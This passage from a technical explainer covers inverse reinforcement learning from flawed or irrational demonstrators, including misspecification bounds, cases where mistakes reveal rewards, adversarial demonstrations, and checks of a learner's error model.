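Hong and colleagues also show that the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount factor or in the demonstrator's beliefs about transitions. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which excludes alternatives such as the 198-point bonus. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity is typical. The bound can also be very loose. With two actions, a largest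 reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of 3.6, about seven times the divergence between choosing by coin toss and choosing one action nine times in ten.

Their experimental results are more encouraging than the worst case. In three gridworlds, the learner had to infer the reward for reaching a goal from simulated demonstrators who either underestimated the 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction or cared too little about later rewards. In a version of Lunar Lander, it had to infer the position of the landing pad from demonstrators who misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning. In both settings, the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the divergence.

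Hong and colleagues then collected Lunar Lander flights from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. The people tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers changed the learner's model in steps from a near-optimal pilot to the imitation policy, and the inferred position became more accurate as the model approached the human one. They saw no sign of a small mismatch causing a huge error. But each of these experiments had only one unknown reward parameter, so the learner had little opportunity to confuse one preference with another.

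### When mistakes reveal more than perfect behaviour

A learner with the right error model can sometimes learn more from flawed behaviour than from optimal behaviour. Suppose the long aisle is better by either 1 point or 3. An optimal worker always takes it, so the log is the same in both cases. A Boltzmann worker with β = 1 takes it on 73% of trips if the difference is 1 point and 95% if it is 3. After 30 trips, a learner given the correct β can identify the right case about 96% of the time.

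Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks with a single choice, optimal behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while a fully known Boltzmann policy identifies it exactly. They also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 random tasks with 10 states and 64 possible rewards. They scored the learner by log loss, the negative logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward. With 30 recorded steps, seven of the eight kinds had at least one setting that gave a lower loss than a rational demonstrator. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

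In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a learner that guesses has a log loss of 1.39. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the loss was 1.38, because the driver merged into the gap between two cars whatever the reward. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, it left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough and otherwise merged, so the loss fell to 0.69, equivalent to narrowing four possibilities to two.

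Mistakes help in these cases because how likely they are depends on the reward. A lapse that is equally likely whatever the worker wants gives no information about the reward and only adds noise to the log.

The advantage disappears if the learner has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically irrational person as a Boltzmann demonstrator could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In the cart example, suppose the worker overlooks the water and takes the wet aisle on nine trips out of ten. With three equally likely hypotheses about the long aisle's advantage (1, 0 or −1), the prior has a log loss of 1.1. After the ten trips, a Boltzmann learner with β at 2.20 gives the true hypothesis a probability of about two in a hundred million, which is a log loss of 17.6.

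An approximate model of the demonstrator's errors may be enough to prevent this. In many of the tests, a learner given the right type of irrationality but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann errors. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. All the demonstrators were simulated, so these results don't establish how often researchers can identify a real person's type of irrationality.

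### Errors that someone chooses

An IRL method that tolerates accidental errors may not tolerate deliberate ones. Alipanah and Pant (2025), in *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities*, tested MaxEnt IRL on 1,000 demonstrations from Cliff World, a grid with heavily penalised hazards. Some came from an expert and the rest from an adversary who aimed for a low true reward while keeping average features within a set distance of the expert's. When 10% of the demonstrations were malicious, the learned policy's average return fell by about 10 units. It fell less when the adversary had to match the expert's features closely.

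*Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations* (Alipanah, 2025) reports that random demonstrations did substantially less harm than the same share of malicious ones. In a second grid, Four Rooms, performance fell only with the largest malicious shares and the loosest limits on the features. The size of the effect depends on the task, but a method that passes a test with 10% random errors may still fail when someone chooses the errors.

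### Checking the error model

Held-out likelihood is the simplest check. The learner fits its model to some of the recordings and calculates how probable the model makes the rest. Holding out a whole layout or shift is a better test than holding out random trips, because a wrong model can still predict choices similar to those it was fitted to.

For example, a Boltzmann model and a model with 10% lapses can both fit the lapsing worker's error rate of 14% in the layout with ten extra metres. In the layout with thirty extra metres, the Boltzmann model predicts an error rate of 0.4%, while the lapse model predicts the true rate of 5.1%. Over 100 trips in that layout, the data are typically about 3,000 times as probable under the lapse model as under the Boltzmann model.

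Plotting mistakes against stakes can show what is wrong with a model. When the wrong aisle adds 10, 20 and 30 metres, the lapsing worker's log-odds of choosing correctly level off at 1.8, 2.7 and 2.9, whereas without lapses they would be 2.2, 4.4 and 6.6. If the worker favours one side when the two aisles are identical, the cause is probably a habit. The learner must measure the stakes independently of its own reward estimates, for example by distance, because an error in the model would distort those estimates too.

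More data narrow the posterior even under a wrong model, so a narrow posterior isn't evidence that the model is right. Comparing posteriors from different parts of the log is more informative. From 200 of the lapsing worker's trips in each layout, a Boltzmann learner would typically put the cost of ten metres between 1.4 and 2.2 using the first layout, and between 0.8 and 1.2 using the second. These ranges don't overlap, so something in the model must be wrong. Combining the data would hide the conflict and give a range of about 1.0 to 1.5, which excludes the true value of 2.20.

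A researcher can also test rival error models in simulation before relying on any of them. The researcher picks a reward, simulates a demonstrator who lapses, tires or overlooks the water, and runs the learner on the simulated demonstrations. If the learner's log loss is worse than the prior's, that kind of error is dangerous for this learner in this task. The mismatch may not matter if the learner still recovers a reward that leads to the right route.

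None of these checks can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as the demonstrator overlooking wet floors or not minding them. If the robot would take different aisles depending on which explanation the learner adopts, the learner needs to observe a trip on which the explanations predict different choices, such as one past a warning sign.
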